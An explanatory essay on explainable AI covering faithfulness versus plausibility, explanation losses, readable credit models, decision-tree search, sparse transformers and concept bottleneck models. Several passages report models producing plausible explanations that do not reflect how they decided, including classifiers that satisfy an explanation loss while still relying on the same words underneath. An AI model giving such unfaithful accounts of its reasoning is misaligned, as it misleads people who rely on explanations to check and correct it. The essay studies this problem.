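# Why building AI systems that also explain their reasoning is harder than building black-box systems

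## What an explaining system must learn that a black box need not

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of AI systems whose decisions people can understand and check. It exists as a separate field because of how engineers now build most AI systems. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a research program that diagnosed bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. A modern machine learning model has no such list. It is a formula containing anywhere from a handful to many billions of numbers, which an automatic procedure has adjusted until the outputs are right. People can inspect every number in a large model and still not know why a given input leads to a given output. A model like this, trained only to produce the right outputs and with inner steps that people cannot read, is called a black box.

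An explanation is whatever a system gives besides its answer to show why it gave that answer. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between words highlighted in the input, free-form sentences that justify the answer, and chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering. Other systems offer a short rule or a set of named concepts.

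The demand for explanations comes mostly from people who must act on a decision or live with it: a judge reading a risk score, an applicant rejected by a bank, a fact-checker deciding how far to rely on a verdict. Engineers also want explanations because a good test score can hide a bad method. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, describes one case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of equipment and has no medical content. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say explanations are unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as advertising, and for tasks where a person can check the output afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

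### Training on answers alone

For example, a bank that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan starts with records of past loans. Each record pairs an input (income, debts, missed payments) with a label, the known answer (repaid or defaulted). The bank sets some of the records aside and trains a model on the rest.

The model turns an input into a prediction, such as a probability of 0.8 that an applicant will repay. The prediction depends on the model's weights, adjustable numbers that usually start out random. A loss function measures the error as a single number, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. If the applicant did repay, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the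 loss, and moves every weight a little way in that direction. It then repeats this with the next batch of records, thousands or millions of times. At the end the bank runs the model on the records it set aside. The share it gets right, called the test score, estimates how the model will do on new applicants.

Such labels are awkward to use when many outputs would be acceptable, as when a language model writes a program or solves a maths problem in prose. Developers then often use reinforcement learning. The model produces several attempts, a reward function scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a maths problem, the reward might be 1 if the final number matches the known result and 0 if it does not, regardless of the working that led to it.

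Black-box training does not constrain how a model reaches its predictions. Two loan models that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if one weighs debts against income and the other uses the applicant's postcode. Training can therefore produce any internal method that lowers the loss. Much of the convenience of black-box training comes from this freedom, some of which is lost when the system must also explain its reasoning.

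### Three requirements and one missing label

An explaining system has to give the right answer and an explanation that people can follow and that matches what actually produced the answer. The difficulty becomes clearer when we consider where the training signal for each requirement would come from.

The training signal for answers comes from real-world outcomes or paid annotators. For example, a label recording whether a loan was repaid can be used for every model trained on that record.

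An explaining system can sometimes learn by imitating human explanations. Annotators can mark the words in a review that justify its rating, outline the object in a photograph, or write out a reason in a sentence. This work is slow, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) note in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that such targets may be noisy, incomplete or too coarse. A larger problem is that annotators record how a person would justify the answer, which may not be how the model reached it. An annotator might mark "three missed payments" as the reason for refusing credit when the model may have based its refusal on the applicant's postcode.

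No labels exist for whether an explanation matches how the model actually reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard argument in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, or write training examples that do, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. The right explanations also cannot be worked out once and reused across models, because a word that changes one model's decision may have no effect on another's, as Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Even for a single model, explanations can go out of date during training, since each step changes the weights and possibly the reasons for the model's decisions.

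Researchers can make substitute explanation labels from the model's own behaviour. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this for two open language models that judged whether short texts were positive or negative. They blanked out one word at a time and measured how far the model's probability for its own answer fell. The word with the largest drop, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early", became the training label for the most important word. This method needs an extra run of the model for every word in the text, and the labels are rough. Blanking out the labelled word changed the smaller model's answer only 34% of the time, though this was well above the 12% for words the model itself had named. One-word labels also miss cases where several words act together. Still, training on them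 raised the smaller model's explanation score on new texts from 0.12 to 0.30, whereas training on the correct positive-or-negative answers left it at 0.13.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is the usual reference for two terms central to the subject. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the answer, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and human approval is evidence only of plausibility.

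An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the system reached its answers.

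Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. A model may reach a wrong answer and report its bad reasoning accurately, which helps someone looking for errors. An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case for a judge who takes the explanation of a reoffending score to be the real basis of the score. Careful users can be misled too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain their own answers, cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

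If a problem has one natural solution method and a model is good enough to use it, a model trained to imitate human reasons may describe its own method accurately by coincidence. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) raises this possibility after finding that explanations that imitated human ones were about as faithful as those of models trained to follow instructions. This coincidence can't be relied on for problems that can be solved in several ways, which are the problems where an explanation adds most.

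Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) sets out this limit for scientists who use models to study the world. For example, an explanation may correctly report that a loan model relies on postcodes, but no improvement in the explanation will show whether postcodes play any causal part in people defaulting.

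### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

The simplest response to the missing label is to leave the black box unchanged, which preserves its accuracy, and apply a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. One such method fits a simple model that imitates the black box near a single input. Another highlights the regions of an image that most affected the output.

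Rudin objects that a simple model built to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it agreed with the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. If it agrees on 90% of inputs, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones. Even if the two models agreed on every output, they might reach those outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a simple model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin says only that it may well not depend on race beyond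 those correlations.

The alternative is to change the model's form or its training so that the explanation is part of how the system works. Rudin favours this route and holds that the explanations of such models are faithful to what the models compute. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious and argue that the makers of these models still have to prove this. Their example is attention, the set of numbers that determines how much each input word contributes at a given step inside many language models. Researchers at first treated these numbers as a ready-made explanation, but later studies cast doubt on that reading.

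The two main ways to build explanations into a system are to add a term to the loss and to restrict the kind of model that training may return.

### Adding the explanation to the loss

The combined objective is short:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss is the ordinary error on the answers. The explanation loss measures how far the system's explanation is from a human example. The developer chooses the weight λ (lambda), and setting it to zero gives standard training.

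Suppose that training could end at one of two models. Model A has a task loss of 0.20 and an explanation loss of 0.90. Model B is a little worse at the task (0.25) and much better at explaining (0.30). If the explanation loss is multiplied by λ = 0.05 and added to the task loss, the totals are 0.245 for A and 0.265 for B, so training favors A. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.29 and 0.28, so training favors B and accepts a higher task loss for the better explanation. The data do not determine the right λ. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes a practical problem as well, which is that weight changes that lower one loss may raise the other, and this conflict can leave the model poor at both tasks.

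The formula has a task term and a plausibility term, but no term for the link between the explanation and the decision. A model can therefore lower the explanation loss without changing how it decides, and there is good evidence that models do so. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with an added term that rewarded attention to the words a person would give as the reason. Measured by attention in the network's top layer only, agreement with the human-style reasons rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale of 100. They then estimated the importance of the same words by methods that the training had not targeted. By one of these methods, agreement went from 58.5 to 58.4, and by another, from 59.0 to 64.5. Attention had changed in the top layer but hardly anywhere below it, where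 the network could go on using the same words as before.

Ferreira and colleagues next forced the explanation loss to stay low and measured importance across the whole network, which leaves fewer places for the old computation to continue. This time the untargeted measures also changed, but classification became less accurate. With one way of measuring importance, the score on the original kind of review fell from 94.4 to 91.1. With another, the score on a different collection of film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8 on average, and results differed greatly between training runs.

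Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar split with pictures. They pasted images of clothing onto photographs and planted a shortcut in the training set that usually went with the correct label: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then randomised the shortcut at test time. Loss terms that compared the model's explanation with the garment's outline improved that match by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. These accuracy figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose λ for each method by its accuracy on the same randomised test. The comparison suggests that changing the evidence available to a model affects its behaviour more than adding a loss term for its explanations.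 Training on garment-only copies worked less well against the tint, which cropping cannot remove.

Training on rewards instead of labels does not remove the problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that a reward model that scores only the text of an explanation cannot distinguish reasoning that led to the answer from a justification written to fit it.

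### What a restriction costs

The other tool is to rule out unreadable models from the start, for example by allowing only lists of at most five rules. Here there is a simple argument that explaining must cost something. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set it out formally. Let H be the set of all models that training could return, and let R be the readable ones among them. Then:

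lowest training error in H ≤ lowest training error in R

The best readable model in a class of models H cannot have a lower task loss than the best model in H, because the readable model is itself a member of H. This holds for any definition of "readable". It also holds for the combined objective, since a model that minimises the sum of task loss and another term cannot have a lower task loss than the model that minimises task loss alone.

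The inequality concerns the training examples, however, and a lender needs a model to predict the outcomes of new loans. Suppose a lender has records of ten loans, and the rule "two or more missed payments means default" fits eight of them. The other two borrowers missed payments but repaid anyway, and they happen to be the only ones of the ten whose phone numbers end in 7. A more flexible model can add "unless the phone number ends in 7" and fit all ten.

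Now 1,000 new applicants arrive, all with two or more missed payments, and 100 of them have a number ending in 7. If 80% of such applicants default, whatever their number, the rule makes 200 mistakes. The flexible model makes 260, with 180 among the 900 people with other numbers and 80 among the remaining 100. But suppose the feature the two exceptions shared was seasonal work, and 80% of seasonal workers who miss payments catch up in summer and repay. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants are seasonal workers, the rule makes 260 mistakes and the flexible model makes 200.

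| Model | Mistakes on the 10 old loans | Mistakes on 1,000 new loans, shared feature is chance | Mistakes on 1,000 new loans, shared feature matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rule | 2 | 200 | 260 |
| Flexible model | 0 | 260 | 200 |

The training scores are identical in both versions of the story, so they cannot settle which model the lender should use.

Dziugaite and colleagues explain the general pattern by splitting a model's error on new data into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set, and estimation error is how much worse the trained model does than that best one. Restricting the set can never lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error, since a smaller set offers fewer ways of fitting coincidences like the phone number. That benefit fades as data accumulate. With 10,000 past loans, the last digit of a phone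 number would no longer line up with the exceptions, so the flexible model would gain nothing from using it. Whether readable models lose accuracy in practice has long been disputed, and the answer depends partly on the kind of data.

Requiring a model to be short enough to read can also make it computationally intractable to learn. Dziugaite and colleagues give a textbook example in which a short formula classifies the data perfectly. The formula consists of three groups of conditions, and the answer is yes if every condition in at least one group holds. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good formula of this form. But every such formula can be rewritten as one long chain of three-part conditions, and an efficient algorithm can learn formulas of that longer form. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, there are 64,000 candidate conditions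 for the chain, so the result may be far too long to read.

Before any search begins, somebody also has to decide what "readable" means for the case at hand. Rudin and colleagues doubt that a single best definition exists. Using few inputs helps with a table of loan records, but a photograph classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Settling on a definition can take several rounds of work with experts in the subject. Rudin and colleagues add that a readable model invariably reveals faults in the data, and that repairing these delays the model's use but improves it.

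## Credit scores and sparse transformers: models simple enough to read

A model restricted to a readable form can be trained without written examples of good reasons, because its own arithmetic serves as the explanation. It is still unclear how much accuracy the restriction loses and how much extra effort it takes. A 2018 contest allows an unusually direct comparison, since readable models and black boxes were applied to the same loans.

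The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose credit score is the most widely used in the United States, ran the contest, called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It published about 10,000 anonymised applications from homeowners for credit lines secured on their homes. Each record held 23 numbers from credit bureau files, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. The label recorded whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments in the first two years, and about half did.

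Accounts of what FICO asked for differ. Rudin, whose group entered, writes that FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), the paper accompanying the group's entry, describes a looser request for explanations of both the whole model and single predictions, and for monotonicity, meaning that the predicted risk may move in only one direction as certain inputs rise. Those terms allowed a readable model without requiring one. The team doubted that FICO would want to release such a model, since a scoring company may prefer to keep a "secret sauce".

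### A credit model made of points tables

The group called its entry a two-layer additive risk model, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, give the full recipe. Every input gets a small table of points. One input, the external risk estimate, is a single number that consolidates other signs of risk, and higher values mean a safer borrower. The team's method split its range at four thresholds, 64, 71, 76 and 81:

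| External risk estimate | Thresholds it falls below | Points towards default |
|---|---|---|
| Under 64 | all four | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | three | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | two | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | one | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | none | −1.094 |

The training program learned these numbers from the repayment labels. It assigned an amount to each of four conditions (an estimate below 64, below 71, below 76 and below 81), and no amount could be negative. An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all four conditions, so the model adds 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 to the starting value of −1.094, which gives 1.799. A lower estimate meets at least the same conditions, so it can never reduce the predicted risk.

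The team then sorted the 23 inputs by subject into ten groups, called subscales, of one to four inputs each. For example, three inputs about the age of an applicant's accounts form one subscale. Each subscale adds up its points and converts the total into its own probability of default. A second layer combines the ten probabilities into a final one, using weights that also cannot be negative.

The reasons for a decision can be read directly from these sums. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the largest contributions came from the subscales for late payments (1.973) and account age (1.947). The team's display lists the inputs behind them, such as an average account age of 48 months or less. However, a reader can trace a decision only as far as the model's inputs, and one of these, the external risk estimate, is itself a summary that someone else computed.

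The group compared its model with standard alternatives, including XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. It trained most of these alternatives twice, once on the original 23 inputs and once on the threshold conditions its own method had produced.

| Model | Accuracy with threshold conditions | Accuracy with original inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | – |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 70.9% |
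| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 71.2% | 70.2% |

These figures are averages over ten splits of the data, and accuracy varied by about two points between splits, so the readable model's lead over XGBoost means little. The group also ran the competing models itself and might have tuned them less carefully than their designers would have. The comparison across columns is more informative. Better preparation of the inputs raised the black boxes' accuracy by two to five points, a bigger difference than the choice of model made once the inputs were good.

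An even simpler entry won first place. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on IBM's toolkit of explanation methods, the IBM team submitted two rules with three conditions each. The rules were 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO tested the explanations by having data scientists with domain knowledge read them and guess what the model would predict. IBM's rules scored highest.

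### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin regards the contest as an example of the mistaken belief that more readable models are always less accurate. Her main illustration of this belief is a chart from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. The chart, published in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals for its Explainable AI programme, shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin points out that it isn't based on data and that neither axis has units. She also doubts that any fair experiment could produce it. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, for example, would confuse the age of a method with its readability.

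She also objects that such a chart assumes a fixed dataset. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The large gains came from reading a model, finding problems in the records and reprocessing them. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin adds that her team could discuss its simple models with the power engineers, whose comments exposed problems in the data.

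Credit scoring had supplied similar evidence long before the contest. In a comment on a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac reported that his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for tables of meaningful inputs. She gives another example from criminal justice, where her group's software, CORELS, produced a three-rule model that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

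These examples suggest that the accuracy gap between readable models and the best unrestricted ones is often too small to matter on new cases. This is consistent with the constraint argument, under which a readable model can never beat the best unrestricted model on the training examples. Rudin explains why such small gaps should be common by building on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy falls within a chosen margin of the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

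The argument starts from noise in the data. Two applicants can have the same 23 numbers, yet one repays and the other loses a job and defaults, so no model can get both right. Such noise makes elaborate models do worse on new data, so developers move to simpler types of model, among which a larger share perform about equally well. Each possible scoring formula can be treated as a point in space, with similar formulas close together. If the good formulas fill a whole region, and simple formulas are spread densely enough that any region of that size contains one, then at least one simple formula is good.

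Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr formalized this in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). The conclusion holds only if simple formulas can approximate complicated ones and the region of good formulas is large. Rudin does not expect that region to be as large where there is little noise.

The models in a large Rashomon set may disagree about individuals, so a bank could choose between two equally accurate readable models, one of which accepts an applicant whom the other rejects. Rudin counts this choice as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. A rejected applicant may object that the reasons, though faithful, come from only one of several equally good models.

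### Where the difficulty goes

The Rashomon argument gives reason to expect that a good simple model exists, but someone still has to find it. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, such as "more than two missed payments", that ends in predictions. Ordinary training improves a black box through small changes to its weights, but no small change turns a test on missed payments into a test on income, so a program has to compare whole alternatives. In 1976 Hyafil and Rivest proved that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete, a result that *Proper decision trees* (2025) cites as foundational. No known method stays fast on every problem of this kind as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

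The number of possible decision trees grows quickly with size. Suppose there are 23 yes-or-no inputs and no path through the tree uses the same input twice. There are then 23 choices for the top test, 22 for each of the two tests below it, and 21 for each of the four tests below those, so a full tree with three levels of tests can take 23 × 22² × 21⁴ forms.

| Levels of tests | Possible trees | Time to check them at a billion a second |
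|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | under a second |
| 2 | 11,132 | under a second |
| 3 | 2.2 billion | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1,800 years |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10⁴⁰ | 5 × 10²³ years |

Real problems are larger. The table covers only full trees, but *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) calculates that a tree with eight end points, or leaves, can have 429 different shapes, only one of which is full. An input such as income also needs several thresholds, each a separate yes-or-no test.

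Older methods avoid the search. CART, the best known, picks the single best first test, then the best test for each resulting group, and never revises earlier choices. It can miss two tests that are decisive together but useless separately. Rudin says that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. When such a tree predicts poorly, nobody can tell whether trees are unsuited to the data or the method missed a good one.

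Modern solvers look for the tree with the lowest total of two quantities, which are the share of training records it gets wrong and a penalty λ for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error. Several shortcuts make the search practical:

- Once the top test is fixed, the records on its two sides have nothing more to do with each other. The solver can find the best left branch and the best right branch separately. For three levels and 23 inputs, this cuts 2.2 billion whole trees to 42,504 checks.
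- The penalty rules out many branches in advance. If λ is 0.01, splitting a group that holds less than 1% of the records can never be worthwhile, even if the split removes every error in the group.
- For the bottom two levels, the solver need not try trees at all. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a routine that counts how often each pair of inputs occurs with each label, and computes the errors of every two-level tree from those counts.

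One standard credit dataset has 1,000 loans and 112 yes-or-no inputs. Going from four levels of tests to five multiplies the number of full trees by about 10³², but *MurTree* (2020) describes one such solver whose running time rose only about fiftyfold. That increase for a single level still limits solvers to small trees, which are the ones people can read. CORELS took under a minute to find its three rules and prove that no other list had a better total. Rudin reports that solvers now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and can list every good one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* presents a newer method for producing such lists.

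People still have to decide what the model should look like, even when they use software to build it. FICO had already specified which inputs needed monotonicity, but Chen and colleagues still had to group the inputs into subscales that made sense to a lender. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this, but she considers the extra time worthwhile when a flawed model could deny someone a loan or their freedom.

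### Whether people catch the errors

FICO's judging exercise tested whether people could predict a model's output from its explanation. A person who can do this may still fail to notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested both abilities with 3,800 online participants.

In one experiment, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula that added, among other things, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two inputs or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment. People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting its output. They did not follow its advice any more closely than people who saw only the eight-input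 formula's predictions, although following the advice would have improved their estimates.

The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimate before encountering the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in a fourth experiment, but disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

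The participants were members of the public working with one kind of formula, so loan officers or judges might do better. Transparency did work as intended for the researchers, who knew which apartments would fool the model because they could read the $350,000 in its formula. Reading a model may help most when someone has time to look for its weaknesses in advance. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Technology Review in *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) that she largely agreed with calls to use readable models wherever the stakes are high.

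### Forcing a transformer to be sparse

A language model has too many parts to fit on a page, but researchers can try to make each part simple. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a list of numbers, called channels, that passes through a stack of layers. Units called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons combine the channels of a single token. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every channel. A concept may be spread across many neurons, each of which also contributes to other concepts.

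Gao and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token of Python code, but cut most of the connections. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each block of the network and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the share of weights kept shrinks gradually. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. With so few connections, the network cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons.

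The team tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, another program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The team calls this set a circuit. Among models with the same general level of skill, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models' circuits.

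The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. When the quotation needs closing, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

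Unlike most written reasons, this explanation can be tested by altering the model. Freezing everything outside the circuits at its average value preserved the models' performance on the tasks, while removing the circuits badly damaged it. Gao and colleagues caution that this kind of freezing is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Very long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. Reading the model revealed an error that ordinary testing might have missed.

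The circuit is only a diagram of numbered parts, and people had to write the explanation. The team did this for three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. That work included removing leftover parts by hand and testing each description by altering the part it described. Names such as "quote detector" are human interpretations and can be wrong or incomplete. Only some parts kept the same meaning throughout the training data. Even in the tidy quotation circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

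*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can each be given an explanation, far more than in dense models. These explanations do not yet add up to an account of why the model wrote a particular line of code.

### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software could recover some of this computation, such as the part spent on the many neurons that stop doing anything during training. But the team does not expect models with scattered connections ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and says it is not feasible to train a leading model this way or to fully interpret one.

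Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes the model both more capable and easier to read. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the model more readable but less capable. The team has not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. It hopes to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to study, but acknowledges that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

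Another use of the method, which takes less compute, is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators called bridges between their layers. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The dense model keeps its full ability under this approach, but the sparse model becomes a post-hoc explanation, whose accuracy has to be checked.

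### Cheap on tables, expensive for language

Readable credit models lose at most about two points of accuracy, while readable transformers need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary ones. Part of the reason is that people have already done much of the work of choosing useful features when they make a table. Chen and colleagues observe that each of FICO's 23 inputs was already meaningful, so the algorithm did not have to construct such features itself. A model trained on text has to build them from the raw text. For example, a table about computer code could have a column for the type of the open quotation mark, but the transformer needs a 12-part circuit to work it out. Most of what a language model has to keep track of is far more complicated.

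Rudin's 2025 paper adds a reason based on noise. Much of what decides whether a borrower will default is missing from the application, so accuracy soon reaches a ceiling and extra complexity helps little. A photograph, by contrast, contains everything needed to recognise a chair. She groups language with vision as low-noise problems, where very complex networks dominate. Language fits this group imperfectly, since many different words could come next in most sentences. But the models that Gao and colleagues trained did keep improving as they grew, so a restriction that uses up computation also makes them less capable.

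Making only part of a network readable may sacrifice less accuracy than making all of it readable. For photographs, Rudin describes networks with an added final layer that compares parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and bases the answer on the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. Concept layers are similar but use named properties instead of example pictures. Both methods make the last step readable, but the layers that build the features remain as opaque as before.

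## Concept bottleneck models: deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a network that estimates a list of named properties of its input and then predicts an answer from those estimates alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates properties such as wing colour and beak shape, then uses them to predict the species. A person can read the estimates, change one that looks wrong and see whether the answer changes.

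Researchers built systems like this for recognising faces and animals around 2009. Ordinary networks soon outperformed them, which suggested that using readable concepts reduced accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this was still true of modern networks.

### Two functions and one loss

The design splits a model into two functions:

concept scores = g(input)

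answer = f(concept scores)

For a knee X-ray, g turns the pixels into ten numbers for findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and f turns those numbers into a grade for the severity of arthritis. Koh and colleagues made such models from existing image networks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match the human label for its concept.

Every training example therefore needs an input, an answer and a label for each concept. The joint version of the training minimises:

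total loss = answer loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

This is the combined objective again, except that f now computes the answer from the explanation, because the concept scores are its only input.

Koh and colleagues compared joint training with two alternatives. In independent training, g learns the concepts from the images and f learns the answers from the human concept labels, so f uses g's scores only after training. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, including their errors. If λ is very large, joint training behaves like sequential training.

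### Birds and knees

The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The knee dataset has 36,369 X-rays, with ten findings as concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3 as the answer. The table gives the share of birds identified correctly and the typical size of the error in the knee grade (the root mean square error).

| Model | Bird species correct | Error in knee grade |
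|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Same network, trained on answers alone | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Same network, concepts as a side task | 83.8% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the black box on knees, but 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points less accurate on birds. The side-task network in the last row also learned to predict the concepts, but its answer did not have to pass through them, and it was the most accurate of the five on birds. So the concept labels were useful for training, and the loss of accuracy came from making the answer depend on the concepts. But editing a concept in the side-task network does not change its answer, so its concepts explain nothing about the decision.

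The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. Koh and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to the trained black box's internal activations to recover the same attributes, and it got 9% wrong.

The team then tested corrections by having a program, rather than a radiologist, replace some of the model's concept scores with the recorded labels, as an expert might. Correcting just two of the ten findings cut the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved, but only after the program had corrected several groups of attributes, such as everything about wing colour. The researchers call the bird results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike.

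Independent training responded best to corrections, although it performed slightly worse without them. Its f had learned from human labels, the same kind of input a person supplies when making a correction. On the knee task, f was a small three-layer network. Replacing it with a more readable weighted sum made corrections less effective, for reasons the team could not explain.

In one test, using concepts made the model less vulnerable to a misleading shortcut. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then swapped the backgrounds at test time. The black box's accuracy fell to 37%, while the bottleneck models scored between 50% and 52%. Several species share a property like red wings, so each property appeared on several backgrounds and the background was a poor guide to the concepts. Koh and colleagues do not expect every list of concepts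 to provide this benefit.

### What the labels cost

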